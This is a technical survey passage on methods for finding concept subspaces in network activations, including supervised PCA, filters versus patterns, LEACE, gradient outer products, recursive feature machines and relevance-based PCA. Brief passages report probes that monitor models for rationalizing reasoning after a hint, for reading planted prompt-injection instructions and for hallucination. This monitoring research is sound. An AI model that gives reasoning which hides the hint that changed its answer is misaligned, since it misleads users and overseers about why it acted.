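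Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, effectively used supervised PCA with many classes. They wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and modular arithmetic, in six forms, including English, Python and mathematical notation, with three examples of each. They then ran PCA on the 18 class means, which is the same eigenproblem as supervised PCA when the classes are equally large. This gives at most 17 directions. They kept ten, which accounted for 85 to 87% of the variance between the means.

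One test of the subspace was to take the part of the activations inside it from a run on one form of a concept and paste it into a run on another form. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped by 90 to 96% with those of the normal run, while pasting ten ordinary PCA directions gave 60 to 74% overlap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pasting ten random directions gave about 99%, and a subspace with no effect on the model's output would also score very high. Deleting the subspace is a more informative test. It changed the models' outputs, but in all five models, deleting only five directions that distinguish the forms changed them more.

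### Weights and patterns

The direction that best predicts a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations,

$$a = (z + n,\; n),$$

where $z$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ now stands for something unrelated. Both have mean zero and variance 1, and they are independent. A least-squares probe for $z$ has weights $(1, -1)$, since $a_1 - a_2 = z$ exactly. But if $z$ increases by 1 while $n$ stays the same, the activations move by $(1, 0)$. The second activation contains no information about $z$ on its own. The probe uses it only to cancel the noise in the first. Anyone who took the weights as a map of where the network stores the concept would wrongly include the second activation.

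Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained this in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. The weights are a filter, and the direction in which the data vary with the concept is a pattern. For a single predictor with weights $w$,

$$p = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top a)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example,

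$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma w = (1, 0), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(w^\top a) = 1,$$

so the formula recovers the correct direction. Neuroscientists still convert weights this way. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a version for several outputs to find which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies $\Sigma w$ to classifiers of brain scans.

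The weights also depend on the penalty. If the least-squares probe has a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|^2$, its weights are proportional to $(1 + \lambda, -1)$, so they turn from the filter $(1, -1)$ towards the pattern $(1, 0)$ as $\lambda$ grows. Two researchers who regularise differently can therefore report quite different "concept directions" for the same layer and labels.

This matters for concept activation vectors (CAVs), the directions that the 2017 method finds for concepts such as "striped", because they are classifier weights. The method scores a concept by the fraction of inputs for which $\nabla y^\top v$ is positive, where $v$ is the CAV, so a sign error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the output in the two-activation example is $y = a_1 + 2a_2$, with gradient $(1, 2)$. Moving along the pattern $(1, 0)$ raises the output at a rate of 1, which correctly reflects that more of the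 concept raises the output. Moving along the weights $(1, -1)$ changes the output at a rate of $1 - 2 = -1$, so the score is 100% with the pattern but 0% with the weights.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose computing CAVs as patterns instead of classifier weights. They fit the activations from the label rather than the label from the activations, which gives $\operatorname{Cov}(a, t)/\operatorname{Var}(t)$ for a label $t$. For yes-or-no labels, this is again the difference of means. This method has no penalty to tune, and scaling up an activation scales up the corresponding entry of the CAV by the same factor, whereas a classifier's weight on that activation would shrink.

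They tested the idea on image networks with concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp pasted onto photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They took the change in activations between an image with the concept and the same image without it as the true direction. The pattern was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. This is what we would expect from the two-activation example. The pattern is therefore better for studying what happens when the concept changes, and the weights are better for detecting it.

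### Removing a concept and separating several

A concept may need more than one direction, and iterative nullspace projection is one way to find out how many. It trains a linear probe for the concept, projects the activations onto the subspace perpendicular to the probe's weights, trains a new probe on the result, and repeats until no probe beats chance. The deleted directions span a subspace for the concept.

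The two-activation example shows a weakness of this procedure. The first round deletes the direction of $(1, -1)$ and leaves

$$\left(n + \tfrac{z}{2}\right)(1, 1),$$

from which a new probe can still partly predict $z$. The second round deletes $(1, 1)$, and then nothing remains. The procedure has used two dimensions for a concept that varies along one, and has destroyed $n$ as well.

LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this with a closed-form solution. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the class means are equal, or equivalently when the covariance between activations and labels is zero. Among all edits of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. For one label and centred activations, with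 $c = \operatorname{Cov}(a, z)$, the edited vector is

$$r(a) = a - c\;\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{-1}c$ is the vector of least-squares weights, and $c$ is the pattern. LEACE uses the weights to estimate how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, it subtracts $(a_1 - a_2)$ times $(1, 0)$, which leaves $(n, n)$, so the concept is removed and $n$ is unchanged. With $C$ classes, LEACE removes at most $C - 1$ dimensions, for the same reason that supervised PCA finds at most $C - 1$.

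Activations can still contain information about the concept when the class means are equal. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that in image classifiers both LEACE and simple projection can leave information in the covariance of the activations, where a quadratic classifier can still detect it.

Researchers may also have labels for several factors and want a separate subspace for each. Running supervised PCA once per factor doesn't ensure that the subspaces are distinct, since a factor with a lot of variance can show up in all of them. Supervised independent subspace PCA, which Su, Knowles and Rabadan (2024) introduce in *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis*, adds a penalty for overlap. With a label matrix $L_j$ for each factor, its linear version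 maximises

$$\sum_j \operatorname{tr}\!\left(U_j^\top X H L_j H X^\top U_j\right) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} \left\| U_i^\top X H X^\top U_j \right\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first sum is the supervised PCA objective for each factor. The second is zero when every coordinate in one subspace is uncorrelated with every coordinate in the others. If we hold all subspaces but one fixed, finding the best remaining one is again an eigenproblem, so the algorithm updates them in turn.

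Su and colleagues tested it on simulated data with three two-dimensional subspaces, mixed linearly into 20 dimensions. One subspace contained two clusters, one a grid and one a ring. The grid had the most variance and dominated every subspace that PCA or supervised PCA found. The new method used labels for the clusters and the grid, and $L = I$ for the unlabelled ring. It separated the three much better and made the ring visible, although a little of the cluster structure remained in the ring's subspace.

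They warn that an unlabelled factor can still end up in one of the labelled subspaces. They also offer a slower version of the method with a stricter penalty, because uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other nonlinearly. Their real datasets come from biology and medicine, and include gene activity in malaria-infected cells. When the factors are correlated, as they often are in text, the penalty will push the subspaces apart and make each one fit its labels somewhat less well.

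### Encoded information that the network does not use

The main objection to all these methods is that a concept can be present in the activations without affecting the output. The third activation of the toy layer is an extreme case, and the studies of sentence properties and shape counting described earlier show that this also happens in real networks. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may represent an applicant's gender, and the practical question is whether its decision depends on that information.

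John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised a more basic worry in 2019, that a probe might learn the labels without much help from the activations. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples perfectly, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that the activations encode the labels. They proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but much more selective, which is one reason to keep probes linear.

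A good selectivity score shows that the activations encode the label in an accessible form, but not that the network uses this information. A probe for the toy concept would be highly selective, since three numbers give it almost no capacity to memorise.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) used iterative nullspace projection to delete properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Removing the properties that probes detected most accurately did not reliably harm word prediction the most.

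But deletion experiments can overstate or understate how much a network depends on a concept. In the two-activation example, nullspace projection also destroys $n$, so a network that used only $n$ would appear to depend on $z$. LEACE avoids that mistake, but if two properties are correlated, erasing one always removes part of the other. A network that does use a concept may show no damage after erasure because a nonlinear copy of the concept survives or because later layers compensate.

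Defenders of probing can also reply that a probe is sometimes useful even if the model doesn't use the information it finds. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests from a model's activations just needs a signal that is accurate on new inputs. Labels also raise the odds of finding a direction that matters, as Tiwari and colleagues showed in their truth-probe experiment.

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for untruthfulness, gave language models a false statement before a question, and traced the probe's reading back to individual words of the prompt. The false statement cut the accuracy of one Llama 2 model on a factual test from 58% to 10%. Masking the words that contributed most to the untruthful reading raised it back to 43%. An earlier probe-based method of choosing the words raised it to only 26%, but did better with two Qwen models on another test.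 These results are only indirect evidence that the models use the probe's direction, because the masked words may mislead them by some other route.

### Correctness in language models

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods and then tested the results with interventions. The researchers gave 11 language models (124 million to 14 billion parameters) questions about common misconceptions, paired with correct or incorrect answers, and looked for a subspace that separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

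Logistic probes reached accuracies of 0.80 to 0.97. When Cho and colleagues restricted the activations to a PLS subspace, accuracy peaked at two to eight dimensions in every model and then fell. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it was 0.76 with three dimensions and 0.62 with 32. Inside the subspace, classifying each activation vector by whether it lay closer to the mean of the correct answers or to that of the incorrect ones came within 0.02 of a trained probe's accuracy. Even a difference of means in the full space scored 0.72 to 0.91.

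A PLS subspace can have more dimensions than the concept, so the models don't necessarily store correctness in two to eight dimensions. In the two-activation example, the first PLS direction is $(1, 0)$. After PLS subtracts what that coordinate predicts, the second activation has a negative covariance with $z$, so the second direction is $(0, -1)$. PLS needs both directions to cancel the noise, although the concept varies along only one. Cho and colleagues don't identify what their dimensions represent, and they point out that a PLS basis doesn't give its individual directions a meaning.

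They then ran three kinds of intervention:

- **Steering.** They added multiples of the probe's normalised weights to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model while it answered 617 new questions. Its error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the strongest negative setting and 52% at the strongest positive one. Random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Five other models showed the same pattern, with total shifts between 2.8 and 10 points across all six.
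- **Swapping.** With distributed alignment search, they learned a subspace whose contents, when swapped between a correct and an incorrect example, should flip the prediction of correctness. In the five models tested, this worked best with one to five dimensions.
- **Erasure.** They removed the correctness direction with a method related to nullspace projection, and linear detection fell to chance in all five models tested.

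Steering is the most convincing of the three, because it changed the models' answers. The effect is modest, and since the researchers moved along the weights, a pattern such as the difference of means might have worked better. The erasure result is much weaker evidence about the models, because the method is designed to make a concept linearly unreadable, so a failing probe mostly confirms that it worked. To show that a model depends on the direction, the researchers would have had to measure its answers after the erasure, as amnesic probing does. Only the swapping test can limit the number of dimensions, but it does so with a new subspace fitted for that purpose. For the smallest GPT-2 model, this subspace had five dimensions, while the PLS subspace had three.

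The result also depended surprisingly heavily on the labels. Probes trained only on the misconception questions averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 accuracy on three other question-answering datasets. On a fourth they scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing, although a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99. The directions of the two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular. This may be partly because each probe also learned to cancel unrelated activity, which differs between datasets. Training on several datasets together raised accuracy on a new one to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but accuracy for the three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56.

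## Gradient outer products of a model or of a probe

The gradient of a linear probe points the same way everywhere, along the probe's weights. A nonlinear function can have a different gradient at each activation vector, and together those gradients can span a whole subspace. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) collects them in one matrix. If $g_n = \nabla f(a_n)$ is the gradient of a function $f$ at the $n$-th of $N$ activation vectors, then

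$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top .$$

The function $f$ can be the rest of the network, which turns the activations into an output, or a probe trained on labels. The formula is the same in both cases, but the method is response-aware with the first choice and label-based with the second.

### Why the top eigenvectors matter

Since a small step $\varepsilon$ along a direction $u$ changes $f$ by about $\varepsilon\, u^\top g_n$, the average squared change is

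$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\varepsilon\, u^\top g_n)^2 = \varepsilon^2\, u^\top G u ,$$

which is largest when $u$ is the top eigenvector of $G$. The next eigenvector is the most sensitive direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. This is the algebra of PCA applied to gradients instead of activations, without subtracting their mean. An eigenvalue of zero means that $f$ has no slope along that direction at any of the collected vectors.

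In the three-activation layer, the gradient of the output is $(0, 2, 0)$ for half of the inputs and zero for the rest. So $G$ is diagonal with entries 0, 2 and 0, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the second axis, which PCA ranked last. Averaging over inputs helps because the gradient at a single input with negative $a_2$ is zero, which is not enough to find this axis.

Squaring the slopes keeps them from cancelling. If the output were $a_2^2$, positive and negative values of the slope $2a_2$ would cancel and the average gradient would be zero, but $G$ would still have an eigenvalue of 4. Squaring also removes the sign of the slopes, so a researcher has to find out separately which direction along an eigenvector raises the output.

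For a function with several outputs, *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) sums the gradient outer products of all the outputs. A language model has a score for every possible next token, so this sum gives directions that matter for any next token. To study one prediction, it makes more sense to differentiate one score, or the difference between two.

$G$ also depends on the scale of the activations. The tenfold rescaling that moved $a_2$ to the top of PCA's ranking cuts its eigenvalue in $G$ from 2 to 0.02. A direction can also rank first in $G$ even if the activations never vary along it, because $G$ measures how the output would change if they did. Principal relevant component analysis addresses both problems by combining the gradients with the activations.

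### Average derivatives and active subspaces

The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1989 method by Wolfgang Härdle and Thomas Stoker for estimating the average gradient of a regression function. The average gradient is enough to find the relevant direction when the function depends on only one and its slopes along that direction don't average to zero. In 2001, Marian Hristache and colleagues estimated gradients locally, used them to find several directions, and used those directions to improve the next round of gradient estimates.

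Statisticians call the general goal sufficient dimension reduction, which means finding the smallest subspace whose coordinates $U^\top a$ contain all the information $a$ has about the label. Gradients help because, if the average label at $a$ is a function $m(U^\top a)$, then by the chain rule its gradient is $U\,\nabla m$, which lies in the subspace. Every eigenvector of $G$ with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore lies there too. But gradients of the average label can miss a direction that affects only the label's spread.

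Ker-Chau Li's sliced inverse regression (1991) has the same goal but doesn't use gradients. It uses the class means of rescaled activations, so for a yes-or-no label it returns the LDA direction. Like LDA, it fails when the class means are equal.

Engineers also use the matrix to find which combinations of inputs they can hold fixed in a simulation, which may have hundreds of inputs and take hours to run. In his 2015 book, Paul Constantine calls the span of the top eigenvectors the active subspace. If the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and we replace $f$ by its average given the coordinates we keep, the mean squared error is at most the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. In the toy layer, the bound and the error are both zero if we keep only $a_2$, while the bound is 2 and the error is 1.36 if we discard it.

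### The model's gradients and a probe's gradients

Now suppose a researcher trains a probe on the toy concept, which is present when $a_3 > 0$. A good probe responds only to $a_3$, so its gradients all point along the third axis, and so does the only eigenvector of $G$ with a nonzero eigenvalue. For the same layer, the same formula gave the second axis when applied to the network's own output.

One could also train a probe to predict the network's output $y$ instead of a label. On the toy layer, this probe's gradients recover the second axis, but the method is less reliable when activations are correlated. Suppose the layer had a fourth activation that was always equal to $a_2$ but that the later layers never used. A probe could predict $y$ from either copy, and regularisation would normally split the weight evenly between them, so the top eigenvector would point along both. The network's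 own gradient is zero for the unused copy, but a probe can't learn this from any amount of data from ordinary inputs, because the two copies are always equal.

It may be possible to estimate the network's matrix $G$ without computing gradients. Let $W$ be the weight matrix that the next layer applies to $a$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $W^\top$ times the gradient with respect to $Wa$, so the output can't be sensitive to a direction that $W$ maps to zero. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes the much stronger claim that training makes $W^\top W$ roughly proportional to $G$. If so, the directions that a layer's weights amplify most are the ones to which the output is most sensitive.

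They proved this for two special training procedures and tested it more widely. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. These networks were fully connected, so the result may not hold for transformers.

One of their experiments also checks the gradients against an intervention. They trained a network to detect whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it reached 91% accuracy. The gradient matrix for the pixels highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. A method based on the lipstick labels might well have selected the mouth instead.

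### Recursive feature machines

To get more than one direction from a probe, the probe has to be nonlinear. A generic nonlinear probe, however, struggles with thousands of activations when most of them are irrelevant. The recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses $G$ to shrink the irrelevant directions and then trains again. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, apply it to language models as follows:

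1. Start with the matrix $M = I$, which treats all directions equally.
2. Fit a kernel ridge regression to the labels. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $f(a) = \sum_n \alpha_n K_M(a_n, a)$, with

$$K_M(a, a') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(a-a')^\top M\,(a-a')}\right).$$

3. Compute the average gradient outer product $G$ of $f$ over the training vectors.
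4. Set $M = G$ and return to step 2.

They run ten rounds. The constant $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The weights $\alpha_n$ have the closed form $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$, where $K$ holds the similarities between training examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Mallinar and colleagues use the square root of $G$ in the last step, which makes the reweighting gentler.

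In the toy layer with $M = I$, the average squared distance between two random activation vectors is twice the sum of the variances, or 28. The irrelevant first activation contributes 18 of this and $a_3$ only 8, so two inputs with nearly the same $a_3$ can be far apart. Once $M$ contains only the third direction, such inputs are neighbours whatever their $a_1$, and the next regression can average over many more relevant examples.

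A linear probe would have found the third axis too. It would fail if the label were the product $a_1 a_3$, because neither activation has any covariance with the product. A nonlinear predictor that learned the product would have the gradient $(a_3, 0, a_1)$, and so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors with the two nonzero eigenvalues span the plane of $a_1$ and $a_3$. The same reasoning applies to the label "$|a_3|$ is large", on which the linear methods failed.

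In a more dramatic example, Mallinar and colleagues trained recursive feature machines to add two numbers modulo 61, that is, to find the remainder after dividing the sum by 61. Only $M$ changed between rounds. Each kernel regression fitted the training examples perfectly, but for about eight rounds the machine got almost every new example wrong. Its accuracy on new examples then rose sharply to 100%.

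The final matrix had a regular striped pattern and was not low-rank, so no small subspace contained the solution. Keeping only the top few eigenvectors would have lost most of it. Checking how fast the eigenvalues fall is therefore worth doing before interpreting the first one or two eigenvectors.

The difference between weights and patterns also applies to nonlinear models. Take the earlier two-activation layer $a = (z + n,\, n)$, where $a_1 - a_2$ predicts $z$ perfectly. This predictor's gradient is $(1, -1)$ everywhere, so the top eigenvector of $G$ also points that way, although the concept moves the activations along $(1, 0)$. Multiplying the eigenvector by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ recovers the direction $(1, 0)$ here, as it did for the linear probe.

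The labels can also depend on the model's own computation. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) adds a prefix to some prompts, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. It labels each of these prompts by how much the model attends to the prefix, instead of labelling them all 1. The method is therefore no longer purely label-based in the sense used so far. However, the machine still differentiates its own predictor, and the model's output need not be sensitive to the directions it finds.

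### What the repetition does

Nobody has a full theory of the procedure with a nonlinear kernel, but Cheng and colleagues work out the linear case exactly. Their predictor is $f(a) = ABa$, where $B$ reweights the directions and $A$ is a linear readout. Each round fits $A$ by ridge regression, writes $F = AB$ for the combined predictor, and updates

$$B \leftarrow (F^\top F + \epsilon I)^{1/4}.$$

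The gradients of a linear function are the rows of its matrix $F$, so its gradient outer product is $F^\top F$. This is only interesting with several labels, because one label gives $F$ a single row and so only one direction.

Suppose the activations are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true relation is $y = Ea$ plus noise, and the data is unlimited. The first ridge fit is then $F = E/(1 + \lambda)$. Its gradient outer product has the same eigenvectors as $E^\top E$, so the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly. Later rounds only change the weights of the directions inside it.

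Those weights change in a useful way. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$, a direction whose true strength is $s$ and whose current fitted strength is $f_t$ gets the new strength

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s\, f_t}{f_t + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and two directions of true strengths 2 and 0.4, the first fit shrinks both strengths by a third, to 1.33 and 0.27. The second fit gives 1.45 and 0.14, and further fits approach 1.5 and 0. In general, repeated fitting subtracts $\lambda$ from each strength and eliminates directions weaker than $\lambda$, whereas ordinary ridge regression would have kept the weak direction. Repetition therefore favours predictors that use few directions, which is useful when searching for a small subspace.

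With $n$ examples and $D$ activations, the error in the learned matrix is at most of order $\sqrt{D/n}$, and it doesn't build up over the rounds even though every round reuses the same data. This bound is small when there are many more examples than activations, but applications to language models often have a few hundred examples and several thousand activations, which makes it too large to be of much use. The linear theory also doesn't explain the modular arithmetic result, because the first update was far from sufficient there.

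### Detecting hallucinations and other concepts

Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues used recursive feature machines to look for concepts in language models (*Science*, February 2026). According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding the patterns for a concept and steering with them took less than a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 examples. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, co-author Radhakrishnan compares unsupervised methods to fishing for one species with a big net, and using labelled prompts to fishing with bait. For "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that weren't.

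Beaglehole and colleagues trained hallucination detectors on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for about 4,000 question-and-answer examples from HaluEval, a benchmark that contains correct and made-up answers. With the best single layer, the recursive feature machine scored 91.6% on new examples of the same kind and logistic regression scored 92.8%. A contrastive method, which takes the first principal component of the differences between activations with opposite labels, scored 77.3%. Training a predictor on the labels therefore worked much better than the contrastive method, but the nonlinear predictor did no better than the linear one.

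The results were different when directions learned from the question-and-answer data were tested on HaluEval's general user requests. The recursive feature machine scored 82.0% and logistic regression 71.0%, which is the study's best evidence that the more complicated method finds something a linear probe misses.

It isn't clear that nonlinearity is the reason, though, because the machine's detector used two eigenvectors, while logistic regression has only one direction. The researchers also had labelled validation examples from the general requests, so the result shows that the directions transferred, but it doesn't necessarily show that a finished detector would work unchanged on a new kind of text.

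Their other tests, on two Llama models and one Gemma model, had mixed results. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, again with the best single layer. On harmful requests to AI agents, the recursive feature machine beat linear regression by 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the model. On toxic chats it scored lower by about 0.05 to 0.08. The two methods were within about 0.01 of each other on telling truthful from untruthful answers.

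Mirtaheri and Belkin report another case where recursive feature machines did better than linear probes. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and labelled a response "motivated" if the hint had made the model switch to the hinted answer. The machines predicted these switches from the activations just before the model began its written reasoning, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. The labels come from the model's behaviour, but the researchers leave open whether the features their probes use help cause the switch.

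A more flexible probe can also do worse than a linear one, even when it could learn the same linear function. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains probes to detect whether an AI agent has read instructions planted in its input. On held-out data, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.964 over four layers, while one type of neural-network probe averaged 0.897 and fell to 0.81 in its worst layer. These networks were not recursive feature machines, so they lacked the step that shrinks irrelevant directions.

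One simple explanation for these mixed results is that when the class means differ clearly, a linear probe can capture most of the useful information, and a nonlinear probe's extra flexibility mainly makes it more likely to overfit.

Scores from the best layer also make weak directions look good. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, projected the activations of Llama 3.1 8B onto one direction per layer and tried to detect 11 concepts from that single number. Directions from recursive feature machines reached 95% accuracy on average over all layers, compared with 67% for random directions. In the best layer for each concept, the figures were 99% and 90%. A best-layer score of 90% on tasks like these is therefore very weak evidence that a method has found the right subspace.

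## Finding the subspace that carries a prediction: principal relevant component analysis

Unlike the average gradient outer product, Chormai and colleagues' principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) combines the model's response with the activations. It favours directions along which the activations are large and increase the model's output. PRCA builds on attribution methods, which produce relevance scores.

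### Dividing an output among activations

The simplest attribution method, gradient × input, gives activation $j$ the relevance

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

For the three-activation layer with output $y = 2\max(0, a_2)$, the input $a = (3, 1, 2)$ gives an output of 2 and a gradient of $(0, 2, 0)$, so the second activation gets a relevance of 2 and the others get 0. The relevances add up to the output, a property called conservation.

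Gradient × input doesn't always have this property. Suppose $y = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both activations are 1. The output is 1, but it has stopped rising, so the gradient is zero and neither activation gets any credit. Two other methods handle this case better:

- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference point, usually zero, to the actual activations. Here the gradient is $(1, 1)$ on the first half of the line and zero on the second, so each activation gets 0.5.
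- **The Shapley value**, which comes from game theory, starts with every activation at zero and restores them one at a time. Each activation is credited with the average change it causes over all possible orders. Here the first to arrive raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5. The number of subsets to evaluate doubles with every extra activation, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

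Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. If a neuron $k$ sums the contributions $a_j w_{jk}$ and has received relevance $R_k$, the basic rule divides $R_k$ in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

A neuron with a relevance of 4 that receives contributions of 6 and −2 splits its relevance in proportion to them, into shares of 6 and −2. The negative share is evidence against the prediction. A common variant, LRP-γ, multiplies each positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions become 12 and −2 and the shares become 4.8 and −0.8, so large opposing shares shrink.

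LRP takes about one forward and one backward pass, as computing a gradient does. It conserves total relevance from layer to layer if the neurons have no constant terms. But someone has to choose a rule for each kind of layer, and transformers need special rules, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains.

### The relevance of a subspace

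These methods assign credit to individual activations. To assign credit to a subspace, Chormai and colleagues split the activation vector into $a = \sum_k U_k U_k^\top a$ and assign credit to the coordinates $h_k = U_k^\top a$.

With gradient × input, the derivation takes one line. Write $c$ for the gradient with respect to $a$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $h_k$ is $U_k^\top c$, so the relevance of the subspace is

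$$R_k = h_k^\top (U_k^\top c) = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

LRP leads to the same formula:

1. Run LRP from the output back to the layer, which gives each activation $a_j$ a relevance $R_j$.
2. Each activation is a sum of contributions from the subspaces, $a_j = \sum_k (U_k h_k)_j$.
3. Divide $R_j$ among the subspaces in proportion to these contributions, and add up what each subspace receives:

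$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{(U_k h_k)_j}{a_j}\, R_j .$$

4. Define $c_j = R_j / a_j$, or zero where $a_j$ is zero. The sum becomes $(U_k h_k)^\top c$, which equals $(U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$.

The vector $c$, called the context vector, summarises how the output responds at one activation vector, and its value depends on the attribution method. For gradient × input it is the gradient, and for integrated gradients it is the gradient averaged along the line from the baseline to the activation vector. Shapley values don't fit the formula exactly, so Chormai and colleagues compute them for the activations and then use the LRP rule for the last step.

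Because the blocks $U_k$ together fill the space, the relevances of all the subspaces add up to the layer's total, $a^\top c$. But one subspace's relevance can exceed that total. Take $a = (3, 1, 2)$ again, with $c = (0, 2, 0)$, and the direction $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Here $u^\top a = 2.83$ and $u^\top c = 1.41$, so $u$ has a relevance of 4, although the output is 2, and the rest of the space has a relevance of −2. The direction $u$ weights the first two activations equally, and the first has no effect on the output, yet for this input $u$ has more relevance than the second axis, which has a relevance of 2. A subspace's relevance for a single input is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

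The formula works for any subspace, however a researcher found it. Hong and colleagues' related method for language models separately traces what a chosen subspace and the rest of the space contribute to the output. They used a classifier to find a subspace for the prompt's language. The part of the activations inside it led to words in that language, such as "nicht", while the part outside it carried the meaning. They chose the subspace using labels, whereas PRCA uses the model's response.

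### The subspace with the most relevance

PRCA looks for the $d$-dimensional subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of inputs:

$$\max_{U^\top U = I}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\big].$$

The solution takes three steps:

1. The relevance $a^\top U U^\top c$ is a single number, so it equals its own trace. Moving the factors round gives $\operatorname{tr}(U^\top c a^\top U)$.
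2. The matrix $ca^\top$ isn't symmetric, but $u^\top (ca^\top) u$ and $u^\top (ac^\top) u$ are equal for every $u$, so we can replace $ca^\top$ by the average of the two. The objective becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(U^\top M U)$ with

$$M = \mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top].$$

3. This is the trace problem from supervised PCA with a different matrix. The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $M$ with the $d$ largest eigenvalues, and the average relevance of the subspace is half the sum of those eigenvalues.

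If $c = a$, then $M = 2\,\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, and the method reduces to PCA without subtracting the mean from the activations ("uncentred" PCA). Ordinary PCA therefore amounts to assuming that the output responds to each activation in proportion to its size. Unlike the matrix in PCA, $M$ can have negative eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors are directions that on average count as evidence against the prediction.

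In the toy layer, the context vector is $(0, 2, 0)$ when $a_2$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the average of $a_2 c_2$ is the average output, $2\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, a_2)] \approx 0.80$. The first and third activations are independent of $c_2$ and have mean zero, so their products with $c_2$ average to zero. The only nonzero entry of $M$ is therefore the second diagonal entry, about 1.60, so PRCA returns the second axis. Averaging also solves the problem with $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, whose average relevance is 0.40, half that of the second axis.

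Rescaling is less of a problem here than for PCA or the gradient outer product. Under the earlier tenfold rescaling, $c_2$ shrinks by the same factor as $a_2$ grows, so the entry is still 1.60. In general, though, rescaling leaves only the diagonal entries of $M$ unchanged. It can change the off-diagonal entries, and therefore the eigenvectors.

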